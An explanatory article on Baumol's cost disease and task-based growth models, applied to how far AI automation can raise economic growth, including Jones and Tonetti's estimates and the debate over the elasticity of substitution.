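# Slow sectors and cost disease in a long-run AI economy without explosive growth

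## Baumol's slow sector and the basic terms of growth models

Cost disease, or the Baumol effect, is the tendency of costs and prices to rise in sectors that cannot easily adopt new technology, relative to sectors that can. A dictionary entry by Gray (2018) traces the idea to a mid-1960s study of the performing arts by the economists William Baumol and William Bowen. Economists now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI). Cost disease is a main reason why economic growth might not speed up, or might speed up only to a point, even if machines become very good at most work.

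Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices at enormous speed, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Once the inversion takes a fraction of a second, a faster computer saves almost no time. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), state the general principle that what we do well may constrain growth less than "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Baumol had worked out the arithmetic of this half a century earlier, for an economy of factories, schools and orchestras.

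### Baumol's two sectors

*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) sorts economic activities by the role labor plays in them. In manufacturing, labor is only a means to the product. The buyer of an air conditioner doesn't know or care how many hours of work went into it, so manufacturers can keep cutting the hours. In teaching or live music, the labor is nearly the product itself. A half-hour piece for five horn players takes two and a half hours of labor to perform, and an attempt to use less would worry critics and audiences. Output per hour therefore rises steadily in "progressive" activities such as manufacturing, but only sporadically in the others.

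Baumol allowed that this was a matter of degree (a jet gets a visiting lecturer to California sooner, and recordings compete with concerts). But he insisted that an activity's place in the scheme depends on its technology, not on historical accident, and he regarded this as the argument's one essential premise. It is also the easiest to dispute, because sectors can move from one group to the other. Baumol put retailing among the slow activities, but in the US growth accounts that Jones and Tonetti (2026) assembled in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, retail output per unit of labor and capital combined has grown by 1.7 percent a year since 1987, the same rate as in motor vehicles.

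The model has two sectors, and labor is the only input. In the slow sector each worker always produces the same amount, so output is Y₁ = aL₁, where L₁ is the number of workers and a is a constant. In the fast sector output per worker grows at a constant rate r, so Y₂ = bL₂eʳᵗ. Workers can change jobs, which keeps the wage the same in both sectors, and Baumol assumed that it rises in step with productivity in the fast sector. The cost of a unit of output is the wage divided by output per worker, so it stays constant in the fast sector and rises without limit in the slow one. The ratio of slow-sector to fast-sector unit cost, beʳᵗ/a, grows at rate r regardless of how wages change.

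A school or an orchestra can thus become steadily more expensive without getting worse, because productivity is rising in other sectors. Baumol used this result to explain the finances of American cities. Cities spent most of their budgets on education, policing, hospitals and similar services, and he expected those budgets to keep growing even under honest and competent management.

The effect on jobs and growth depends on how buyers respond to the rising price. Baumol asked what would follow if the two outputs stayed in fixed proportion, perhaps through subsidy or because people would not go without the slow good. The fast sector then needs fewer and fewer workers to maintain the proportion, and the workers it releases move to the slow sector. If the fast sector's productivity grows at rate r, and K is the ratio of slow-sector to fast-sector workers at the start, the fast sector's share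 of the workforce at time t is 1/(1 + Keʳᵗ), which shrinks toward zero. With a constant workforce, total output grows at r multiplied by that share, or r/(1 + Keʳᵗ), which also falls toward zero.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, split evenly between two sectors, and each worker makes one unit, so the economy produces 50 units of each good. Productivity then rises tenfold in one sector and stays the same in the other, while people still want equal amounts of both goods. The slow sector must now employ ten workers for every one in the fast sector. About 91 workers make 91 units of the slow good, and the other nine make about 91 units of the fast good. Output of each is about 1.8 times its old level. Even if the fast good needed no labor at all, 100 workers could make only 100 units of the slow good, so output could at most double.

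| Productivity in the fast sector (start = 1) | Workers in the slow sector | Output of each good (start = 1) | Growth of output, if fast-sector productivity rises 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 67% | 1.33 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 91% | 1.82 | 0.45% |
| 100 | 99% | 1.98 | 0.05% |
| unlimited | 100% | 2.00 | 0% |

The first doubling of productivity adds a third to output. All gains beyond a tenfold increase together add only another 10 percent. Coey (2025) applies the same set-up to AI, with computer code as the fast good and houses as the slow one, and finds the same ceiling of twice the starting output.

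The long-run growth rate of total output equals the growth rate of the slow sector's productivity, so growth falls to zero here only because that sector never improves. If its productivity rose by 1 percent a year, workers would still move into it, but growth in total output would settle toward 1 percent a year, and output would have no ceiling.

### When buyers can switch

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily buyers switch between two goods. It is the percentage by which the ratio of the two quantities changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. (Some papers use a parameter ρ instead, where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).) The table shows the extreme case of fixed proportions, where σ = 0 and buyers do not switch at all. When σ is below one, the goods are complements, and people buy relatively less of the good that has become more expensive, but its share of their spending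 still rises. When σ is exactly one, spending shares stay constant. When σ is above one, the goods are substitutes, and spending moves away from the more expensive good.

In the example, the price of the slow good relative to the fast one rises tenfold. The slow good's spending share, its fraction of total expenditure, starts at 50 percent. It rises to 91 percent if σ = 0 and to 76 percent if σ = 0.5, stays at 50 percent if σ = 1, and falls to 9 percent if σ = 2. Since labor is the only cost, workers divide between the sectors in the same proportions as spending.

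As Coey points out, work drifts into the slow sector at any σ below one, not only under fixed proportions (σ = 0), and growth still falls toward that sector's rate. The size of the eventual gain depends heavily on σ, which is hard to measure. With the same even start, total output can rise to at most twice its old level at σ = 0, four times at σ = 0.5 and sixteen times at σ = 0.75, and it has no ceiling at σ = 1. When σ is below one, every good in the model is a weak link, or bottleneck, because output requires all of them and a shortage of any one limits the total. Recent work on AI applies this idea to the individual tasks within sectors.

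Baumol observed both outcomes. Households kept paying for college as fees rose, while great houses and handmade furniture became a small luxury trade. The American record falls somewhere between fixed proportions and free switching. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus (2006) examined industry data for 1948 to 2001 and found that technologically stagnant sectors had rising relative prices and declining relative real output, which is evidence against strictly fixed proportions. These sectors' share of the economy still rose, which tended to lower overall productivity growth.

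### Growth as a weighted average

Spending shares matter so much because they are the weights in measured growth. The growth rate of real GDP, the inflation-adjusted value of everything an economy produces, is the average of the growth rates of the individual goods, weighted by their shares of spending:

g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Here gᵢ is the growth rate of the output of good i and sᵢ is its spending share. Charles Jones, writing for the San Francisco Fed (2002), illustrated the formula with an economy that makes only computers and oranges, where consumers spend half their income on each. Computer output grows by 10 percent a year and orange output not at all, so real GDP grows by 5 percent a year. Growth stays at that rate as long as the shares stay at one half, which is the case when σ = 1. If σ were lower, the spending share of computers would shrink as they got cheaper, and GDP growth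 would slow even though computer output continued to grow rapidly.

In an economy like Baumol's, where labor is the only input and its total is fixed, the formula can use each sector's productivity growth in place of its output growth, because the gains and losses from moving equally paid workers between sectors cancel out. When the fast sector has fallen to 1/11 of spending and its productivity grows 5 percent a year, total growth is 5/11 of a percent, as in the table.

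Official statistics follow the formula closely. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Estimating Methods* explains that American statisticians calculate each year's change in real GDP using the prices of that year and the year before, then chain the annual changes together, so the weights move with current spending. The older practice was to value every year's output at the prices of one base year. In the economy of computers and oranges, that method would push measured growth up toward 10 percent, because the growing number of computers would still be counted at their old high price. In real data, growth in 1998 was 6.6 percent in 1992 prices but just under 4 percent with moving weights. Whether moving weights fully capture what people gain from very cheap goods is a separate question about how prices are measured.

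### Income shares, productivity and long-run paths

The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital, such as buildings, machines and computing power. Baumol left capital out of his model, so workers receive all the income in it, and it cannot show how income would be divided between workers and owners of capital. The slow sector's share of spending also differs from the labor share, since a hospital bill pays for scanners as well as nurses. Jones and Tonetti put the capital share in American private business at 35 percent in 1950 and 42 percent in 2023.

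Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that growth in measured labor and capital does not explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) calculates total factor productivity by dividing an index of real output by an index of the two inputs combined. In 2025, output in American private business rose by 2.6 percent and combined inputs rose by 1.7 percent, so total factor productivity rose by 0.8 percent after rounding.

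On a balanced growth path, output grows at a constant rate and income shares are stable. The United States came close to this for most of the twentieth century, and growth economists usually want models that can reproduce it. Baumol used "balanced growth" differently, to describe an economy that keeps its outputs in fixed proportion. The growth rate of such an economy keeps falling toward its limit.

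In semi-endogenous growth models, productivity growth comes from research, and ideas get harder to find as their stock builds up. Suppose the flow of new ideas equals SAᵠ, where S is the amount of research, A is the stock of ideas and φ is below one. The stock then grows at the rate S/A¹⁻ᵠ. Because the denominator keeps rising, a constant research effort yields ever slower growth. Steady growth requires research to expand, and Aghion and colleagues give the resulting growth rate of ideas as the growth rate of research effort divided by 1 − φ. With φ = −2, the value that Jones and Tonetti use, research has to expand by 3 percent a year for ideas to grow by 1 percent. In older versions of these models, humans do the research, so population growth ultimately determines the growth rate of ideas.

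Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosive growth. In the first, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In the second, output becomes infinite in finite time. A simple feedback is enough to produce the second kind. If output grows by 2 percent a year at first, and the growth rate rises in proportion to output, the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, and the one after that about six. The infinitely many doublings take 50 years in total. No real economy could complete such a path, so a model that produces one has left out whatever would eventually stop it.

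### What "non-explosive" covers

Growth is non-explosive if its rate stays below some finite bound forever, so it can still be very fast. In one of the futures that Jones and Tonetti simulate for the American economy, people must always perform a small set of essential tasks, at which they improve by 0.5 percent a year, and the whole economy's growth eventually slows to about that rate. In another, the fraction of tasks left to people falls toward zero without ever reaching it, and growth approaches 19 percent a year. The economy would take about 140 years to double at the first rate and about four at the second, which Jones and Tonetti call "very high" but "not explosive". Under a different set of their assumptions, in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth does explode, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always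 need people.

The term also does not specify the path growth takes to its final rate. In the simulation that ends near 0.5 percent, growth first rises for decades, and for about 75 years its path is hard to distinguish from those of the simulations that end far higher. Output can also rise a great deal before growth settles at a low rate. Coey argues that growth could fall to zero in an economy that AI had already made far richer, since the rate measures only the next year's improvement on a level that may be very high. A cap on the level of output is a much stronger condition than a cap on its growth rate. In Baumol's model, output is capped only while the slow sector makes no progress at all. If that sector improves by even half a percent a year, output eventually passes any given level.

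## How hard-to-automate tasks limit the gain from automating the rest

Baumol compared whole sectors, but the same arithmetic applies to the separate steps within a firm or a job. A hospital may need hardly any staff for billing and still need as many nurses as before. Economists who study AI therefore usually divide work into tasks, an approach that Jones and Tonetti date to a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira. They can then calculate how much an economy would gain if machines became infinitely good at some tasks. When σ is below one, the gain is finite and can be surprisingly small.

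### Weak links

The economist Michael Kremer gave the weak-link idea its best-known form in a 1993 paper on the "O-ring theory." Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) traces the name to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after its rubber O-ring seals turned brittle in the cold on launch day. In Kremer's model, the value of a finished good depends on the quality of every step, multiplied together. If ten workers each do their step 95 percent right, the good has about 60 percent of its full value. If one step fails completely, the good is worthless, even if the other nine are done perfectly.

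In 2011 Charles Jones applied the idea to whole economies. A textile maker needs raw materials, machines, electricity, trained workers, transport and security, and trouble with any one of them can cut output sharply. He has since used the same reasoning to explain why cheap computing hasn't transformed growth. He notes that a desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times more productive.

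### How the task model works

In Jones and Tonetti's model, total output Y combines the outputs of many tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on. For n tasks, their equation is equivalent to

1/Yᵐ = α₁/Y₁ᵐ + α₂/Y₂ᵐ + … + αₙ/Yₙᵐ, where m = (1 − σ)/σ.

The α terms are fixed weights for the importance of each task, and m is positive whenever σ is below one. The equation is easiest to picture at σ = 0.5, where m = 1. The left side is then the time needed per unit of output, and each task adds to it as each leg of a journey adds to the travel time. A faster train on one leg shortens the journey, but even an instantaneous train would leave the time for the other legs unchanged.

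Tasks are complements in this equation, but within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper. Suppose a clerk earns $40 an hour and checks ten invoices an hour, at a cost of $4 each. A machine that rents for $5 an hour and checks one invoice an hour costs more per invoice, so the firm keeps the clerk. It will switch once the machine can check more than 1.25 invoices an hour, or once the clerk's wage passes $50. In general, firms automate a task when the ratio of machine productivity to worker productivity exceeds the ratio of the machine's rental price to the wage, so they may automate a task even when the machine is much slower than a person.

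When a machine takes over a clerk's task, both methods cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The savings come later because the machine keeps improving, while the clerk would have improved little.

The rule leaves out the fixed cost of preparing a machine for each new task. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds such costs, for example for training or fine-tuning an AI model. Whether AI beats labor at a task then depends partly on how much of the task there is to do, so even a cheap and capable system may not be worth adapting to rare tasks.

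### The gain from infinitely productive machines

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at a group of tasks that account for a fraction s of all spending, and nothing else changes. In a competitive market, each task's share of spending equals its term's share of the sum on the right side of the equation. When the output of the automated tasks becomes infinite, their terms fall to zero, and the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its old size. Yᵐ therefore rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and output itself rises by

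new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The gain is finite because perfect automation removes only some of the constraints on output. Jones and Tonetti work through two cases. The first is automating software, which is about 2 percent of American GDP. The second is automating cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. Labor receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work. The table adds a more extreme case, automating 95 percent of spending.

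| σ | Software (s = 2%) | Cognitive labor (s = 1/3) | Nearly everything (s = 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 | 1.14 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.50 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.38 | 8,000 |

*Output after perfect automation (start = 1).*

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of substitution between tasks of σ = 0.3, at which perfect automation of all cognitive labor raises GDP by 19 percent (they print 18, apparently a rounding slip). When the automated tasks' share of GDP, s, is small, the percentage gain is roughly s multiplied by σ/(1 − σ). In a talk, Jones simplifies this to the rule that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by that task's share of GDP. The rule is accurate for small shares at σ = 0.5, but at σ = 0.3 the gain is less than half the share.

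The result depends little on the assumption that productivity is infinite. At σ = 0.3, doubling the output of cognitive tasks raises GDP by 14 percent, and a tenfold increase raises it by nearly as much as the 19 percent gain from infinite productivity.

The choice of σ matters far more. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a set of slides for a January talk, used σ = 0.5, which put the gain from automating cognitive labor at 50 percent. By March, Jones and Tonetti had lowered σ to 0.3, which cut the gain to 19 percent. Conversable Economist also reports a gain of 19 percent, from the published version of Jones's essay, but in that case AI replaces half of all inputs instead of a third. The formula gives that result only if σ is about 0.2.

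As σ approaches one, the exponent σ/(1 − σ) grows without limit, and so does the gain. At σ = 1, a task's share of spending no longer shrinks as its output grows, so every doubling of that output adds the same percentage to GDP, and infinite output of any one task makes GDP infinite. Each increase can still be very small. If software's share stayed at 2 percent, each doubling of software output would add 1.4 percent to GDP, and software output would have to grow about a quadrillionfold for GDP to double.

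When σ = 1, output still falls to zero if any task goes undone, so Jones and Tonetti aren't strictly right to describe this as the case in which no factor is essential. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), whose main model gives every task an equal and constant share of spending, therefore treats all tasks as essential. But when σ = 1, unlike at lower values, enough of one task can make up for any scarcity of the others, as long as some of each is done.

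The 95 percent column refers to 95 percent of spending, not of tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already performed 81 percent of the tasks in American private business in 2023, but that capital received only 42 percent of the income. Tasks that machines do well become cheap, so even a large share of tasks can account for a modest share of spending.

### More labor per task, less capital per task

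Automation also changes how much labor and capital each task receives. Aghion and colleagues show this in a simple version of the model with identical workers and identical machines. Machines do a fraction β of the tasks, and workers do the rest. Each automated task receives an equal share of the capital stock K, which is K/β, and each remaining task receives an equal share of the workforce L, which is L/(1 − β).

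Suppose the share of tasks that are automated, β, rises from 50 to 60 percent, with the same workers and the same machines. Each remaining human task gets 25 percent more labor, and each automated task gets 17 percent less capital. People also have fewer tasks to cover and machines have more, which magnifies both effects. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.3, output changes as if every worker had become 38 percent more productive and every machine 23 percent less productive. Economists therefore call automation labor-augmenting and capital-depleting. Total output rises only if capital is plentiful enough. In this simple version, where a unit of capital does the same work as a unit of labor, each automated task must have more capital than each human task has labor. When σ is above one, automation instead acts as if machines had become more productive and workers less,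 because the number of tasks machines cover then matters more than the amount of capital in each.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that in American private business since 1950, labor productivity in this sense has grown by 2.3 percent a year, while capital productivity has fallen by 1.0 percent a year. In the model, machines improve at the tasks they already do, but firms keep spreading them over new tasks, which helps to explain this pattern.

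The formula for perfect automation assumes that nothing else changes, so the people who used to do the automated tasks add nothing to output afterwards. If labor did all the work at the start and everyone could move to the remaining tasks, the algebra in Jones and Tonetti's appendix implies a larger exponent, 1/(1 − σ) instead of σ/(1 − σ). This is why output in Baumol's two-sector economy, where workers do move, could rise fourfold at σ = 0.5, while the formula would give only a doubling.

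The difference is large for cognitive work too. If displaced office workers could do the remaining human tasks as well as the people already doing them, labor on those tasks would double. The gain at σ = 0.3 would then be 48 percent instead of 19, and at σ = 0.5 it would be 100 percent instead of 50. Retraining on that scale would be slow and incomplete, so for a given σ the likely gain lies somewhere in between. In the 95 percent case, the 3.6-fold gain at σ = 0.3 would become 72-fold if labor had done everything at the start and the whole workforce could crowd into the last 5 percent. (Jones and Tonetti's long-run simulations do let labor move.)

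Worker mobility also explains part of the gap between these numbers and more optimistic ones. *Consequences of Automating Remote Work*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, classifies 34 percent of American job tasks as remote. In its cautious scenario, σ is 0.5, half of the displaced workers move to other tasks, and GDP roughly doubles. If remote tasks also account for 34 percent of spending, the formula alone would give a gain of about 50 percent, and most of the remaining gain comes from the workers who move.

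### New uses and new tasks

The formula uses what people spend on a task today, which could be a poor guide if the task became nearly free. Epoch AI notes that mechanization shrank agriculture to 1 or 2 percent of American GDP, while powered looms and spinning machines made textiles a larger part of the British economy. If AI follows the pattern of textiles, today's share of spending understates AI's eventual importance.

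In the model, however, a share that rises as the price falls means that σ is above one, so the disagreement is about σ. Britain also sold much of its cloth abroad, which the world as a whole cannot do. Computers so far look more like farming, because their share of American income has fallen since 2000 even though their use has grown enormously.

Jones and Tonetti support the 2 percent figure for software with data on the publishing industries, which include software companies but leave out the programmers who work at banks or carmakers. A broader count would raise the gain roughly in proportion. If software were 6 percent of GDP, automating it perfectly would add about 6 percent at σ = 0.5.

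Tasks that don't exist yet are harder to account for. Jones and Tonetti's list of tasks is fixed, even though new tasks, such as entering data into spreadsheets, have appeared over the past century. Adding tasks to the list could reduce output, because when tasks are complements, each new one is another potential weak link. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat inventions as "new procedures" for old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. Firms pick the cheapest procedure, so a new one has the same effect as a rise in productivity at the existing task.

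In *The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016), by contrast, research also creates new versions of existing tasks, at which people have an advantage over machines, so new work for labor can offset automation. Jones and Tonetti also explored a version in which inventors create new goods that require new tasks. They say it gives many of the same predictions but is much more complicated, and they leave it for future research. Their main model works quite well for better ways of meeting old needs, but it is less convincing for products that meet no existing need, which are also the hardest to forecast.

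### Substitution over longer periods

σ may be higher over decades than over a few years. A hospital that is short of nurses can do little about it this month, but over 20 years it can redesign its wards and treat more patients at home. If σ were 0.75 instead of 0.3, perfect automation of cognitive work would more than triple GDP.

The task model already includes one kind of long-run flexibility, because firms automate more tasks as wages rise. This makes capital and labor easier to substitute for each other than the tasks themselves are, so Jones and Tonetti treat published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor as an upper bound on σ, the elasticity between tasks. But because σ is constant in the model, their argument doesn't account for tasks becoming easier to replace over time, as when a hospital finds a way to need less nursing.

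Epoch AI considers values of σ as high as 10, at which a hundredfold or thousandfold increase in remote work would raise GDP more than tenfold. It supports such high values partly by noting that American output fell only about 9 percent in early 2020, when roughly a third of workers began working remotely. *Comment on Barnett 2025*, a reply to the essay, objects that the tasks that moved online were the ones best suited to it, and that evidence from small shifts may not apply to enormous ones. The second objection also weakens confident claims of a low σ, because those estimates too come from modest changes.

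### Joint work within a task

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions the assumption that either a machine or a person does each task. People often work with AI on a task, and better machines could then directly raise output in the hard-to-automate tasks. For example, a teacher with good AI tutors might teach three classes at once.

A partly automated task can be split into subtasks, as Jones and Tonetti do when they measure past automation. In teaching, for example, the AI tutor does the explaining and marking, while the teacher keeps order and notices who is upset. The teacher's part then becomes the new weak link. If the machine's part is a poor substitute for the person's, with an elasticity of substitution below one, the person still caps the output of the task. If the elasticity is one or higher, unlimited machine input removes the cap.

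Splitting work into separate tasks can also miss how those tasks depend on each other. According to *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, people get better at one task by doing related ones. Automating the first few tasks in such a cluster adds little or nothing, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more, so small early gains would not mean that later gains will also be small.

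Coey also points out that in Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas improves all tasks together. Real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are highest. The formula would still hold, since it measures the gain while the other tasks stay as they are, but such research makes that condition less likely to last. Coey concedes that proposing such extensions is much easier than modeling them.

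Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes the more radical claim that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labor. The blogger expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any economically necessary task, including rewiring old buildings and running kindergartens, and expects limits such as energy to constrain growth instead. But the formula doesn't depend on who or what performs the remaining tasks, and a low σ would make a shortage of energy just as binding as a shortage of people. In practice, though, companies can build power plants faster than a country can raise and train workers.

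## What past automation and the shift to services show

American income per person has grown about 2 percent a year on average since 1870. Electric light, engines, antibiotics, transistors and the internet all arrived in that time, but none of them changed the long-run rate, according to Conversable Economist's account of Jones's essay. This could mean that automation does little for growth, but Jones raises the possibility that growth would have slowed without a steady supply of such inventions.

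Choosing between these readings requires an estimate of how fast the economy would have grown with less automation. Jones and Tonetti attempt this for the United States and use the results in their simulations of the future. Their estimate depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, and economists have obtained different values for σ using different methods.

### Measuring automation since 1950

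Jones and Tonetti start from official accounts of output, labor and capital. These cover private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries (computers, motor vehicles, retail and software) from 1987 to 2017. The accounts don't record which tasks machines took over, or when, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to search the literature for this information.

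For each sector, ChatGPT listed a hundred or more essential tasks that people could in principle do and that the sector needed both in 1950 and today. It then estimated, at roughly ten-year intervals, how far machines had taken over each task. The automated share, β, is the simple average of these estimates across tasks. In private business, β rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. On these figures, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

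Automation makes labor look more productive even if nobody has become better at anything, because workers concentrate on fewer tasks. In the model, this effect equals the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. With an automation rate of 1.7 percent a year and σ = 0.3, it comes to 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 percent a year. Labor productivity in the model's sense grew by only 2.3 percent a year, so automation accounts for all of that growth. The remainder, about −0.1 percent a year, is background progress, meaning people's improvement at their own tasks plus any general gains in efficiency.

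Total factor productivity growth then splits into two parts:

productivity growth = background progress + capital share × machines' lead over people

1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6

Machines therefore improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. In the other sectors, the gap ranges from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers. Jones and Tonetti find it plausible that people improved so little. The official figures already subtract the effect of more education, and a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate was in 1950.

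The words "at least" depend on the assumption that firms tend to automate tasks with high labor costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often find it easy to do what people find hard, such as complex calculation, while the reverse is true of walking and seeing. People need many hours for tasks they do badly, so automating those tasks frees a lot of labor. The argument is reasonable, but Jones and Tonetti haven't tested it and suggest future work do so.

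### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

To measure how much automation contributed to growth, Jones and Tonetti imagine that firms stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the third of tasks they already performed. Those tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero, whereas it actually rose to 42 percent. Machine progress adds to growth in proportion to capital's share, so growth fades toward the background rate. Productivity growth would have been about 1.0 percentage point a year lower on average, a reduction of 87 percent.

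The loss is smaller elsewhere. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed about half of later productivity growth in retail and software, and 57 percent in motor vehicles. It would have removed only 20 percent in computers, where background progress was as high as 9 percent a year. A freeze in 1950 would have removed 28 percent of later productivity growth in agriculture.

The experiment assumes that machines and people would still have improved at their actual rates. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that researchers would probably have worked on other things if firms had been unable to automate new tasks. The 87 percent is therefore a way of dividing up the growth that occurred, not an estimate of what would have happened without new automation.

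The same model can give an answer of zero, because replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to productivity by itself. In the freeze experiment, automation gets credit for all the later improvement of the machines on the tasks they took over. A summary of Jones and Tonetti's February 2026 talk gives another answer, "around half," which matches neither the January nor the March draft.

### How much the results can bear

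The result of this calculation depends mostly on the correction for automation, and both inputs to that correction, the automation rate and σ, are uncertain. The table shows how the results for private business change with these inputs.

| σ | Automation rate | Background progress (% a year, at most) | Machines' lead (points a year, at least) | Growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 (at least) |
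|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | as measured | 0.4 | 2.2 | 57% |
| 0.3 | as measured | −0.1 | 3.6 | 87% |
| 0.5 | as measured | −0.9 | 6.2 | 134% |
| 0.3 | half | 1.1 | 0.1 | not reported |
| 0.5 | half | 0.7 | 1.2 | 45% |

A loss of 134 percent means productivity would have fallen without further automation. Background progress of −0.9 percent a year would cut productivity roughly in half over 73 years, so either people became much worse at their jobs, the economy became much worse at using its resources, or one of the inputs is wrong. The result could be evidence that σ is below 0.5, but it is equally good evidence that automation was slower than ChatGPT estimated. Halving the automation rate at σ = 0.5 gives background progress of 0.7 percent a year, which is unremarkable.

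At σ = 0.3, halving the automation rate almost eliminates the machines' lead. Jones and Tonetti leave the last entry in that row blank, but the lost growth can't exceed the lead multiplied by the capital share, so the guaranteed loss would be only a few percent. The true loss could still be large, because these are lower bounds. Halving the rate would mean that machines did about 64 percent of private-business tasks in 2023 instead of 81 percent, which would be hard to rule out from a list of tasks. The results would be the same if the assumption about labor costs were wrong and the tasks that firms automated had used only half as much labor as the average remaining task.

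In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The March draft uses the same automation rates, and its lower headline figure comes from the lower σ. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to get a margin of error, which would show how much ChatGPT's answers vary but not whether they are biased. The lists leave out work that has appeared since 1950, much of which people still do, so they may overstate automation. Every task also counts equally, so the average depends on how finely ChatGPT divides each kind of work. The published instructions for motor vehicles refer to the fraction of "farms" that had automated each task, apparently a leftover from the agriculture version.

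As long as the measured automation rate is roughly right, every σ in the table implies that machines improved faster than people and that growth relied on giving machines more tasks. The exact figure of 3.6 points is much less certain. The simulations still use it as a point estimate because they assume that people are equally productive at all tasks, which turns the lower bound into an equality.

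Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, offers some support for the task-based view of automation without relying on lists of tasks. He studied 61 American private industries from 1987 to 2021 and found that the measured productivities of labor and capital trade off against each other, as they would if firms were spreading machines over more tasks. These trade-offs explain between a sixth and a third of productivity growth in the model that fits the data best, and can explain all of it in the second-best model.

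Young's lower figures are compatible with the 87 percent because he separates the reassignment of tasks from the improvement of machines and workers, while the freeze experiment combines the two. His figures are more comparable to Jones and Tonetti's answer of zero.

### Computers' small share of income

Computers have improved enormously, but their owners receive a smaller share of American private-business income than they did before the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. According to Jones and Tonetti, that share rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the boom and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Firms use far more computing than they did in 2000, but its price has fallen even faster than its use has grown.

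Jones and Tonetti point out that σ below one predicts this decline. But the size of the decline is only weak evidence about the value of σ. Suppose the price of computing had fallen tenfold relative to other things since 2000, which probably understates the fall. With σ = 0.3 and no new uses for computers, their share would have dropped from 4.3 percent to about 0.9 percent. Price alone would explain the actual share of 3.0 percent only if σ were about 0.84. In the model, automation accounts for the difference between 0.9 and 3.0 percent, because computers took over new tasks and earned income from them.

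New uses for AI matter as much as σ in determining how cheap AI affects the economy. If they keep appearing as quickly as they did for computers, AI's share of income could stay roughly stable for decades while its price collapses. The series uses data published in December 2024, so it doesn't cover the years since.

### Estimates of σ and what they measure

Jones and Tonetti infer the σ between tasks from studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labor, which set an upper bound on it.

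Havranek, Gechert and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of the capital-labor elasticity from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. They attribute this high figure to publication bias, comparisons between countries, and a failure to use information about how firms choose their capital. Correcting for all three lowers the average to 0.3. Young cites the same research for a value of about 0.5, which corrects for publication bias alone. Jones and Tonetti also took 0.5 from it in their January draft, but took 0.3 in their March draft.

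If σ between capital and labor is 0.3, σ between tasks should be lower. But Young cites a review of 77 studies of the American economy that found capital-labor values between 0.45 and 0.87 plausible, and his own estimates are around 0.5. If the capital-labor σ is 0.5 or more, a task σ of 0.3 is reasonable, but so is 0.4. The evidence makes a task σ above one unlikely, but it does not show that it is 0.3.

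More data may not settle the matter either. Economists showed in the 1970s that σ and the direction of technical change can't both be estimated from data on output, inputs and prices without a further assumption. In Young's data, capital per worker grew by 1.7 percent a year from 1987 to 2021, while wages grew by only 0.9 percent a year relative to the cost of capital. If technology had favored neither input, σ would have to be about 1.9, since firms switched to capital by more than the change in relative costs. But σ = 0.5 fits equally well if capital's productivity fell by 2.5 percent a year relative to labor's. Young chooses between such explanations by assuming that the shocks to each input's productivity are unrelated, which he calls "heroic". His main conclusions change little when he relaxes this assumption in several checks.

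Other estimates of σ concern different choices. In *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues find an average elasticity of 1.9 between skilled and unskilled workers in published work, and 0.6 to 0.9 for the United States after corrections. This elasticity describes how employers combine two groups of people with overlapping abilities, so it doesn't show whether more computer code can make up for a shortage of nurses. The elasticity between labor and AI may not be constant, since the model of Lashkari and colleagues derives it from the costs of automating each task instead of fixing it in advance.

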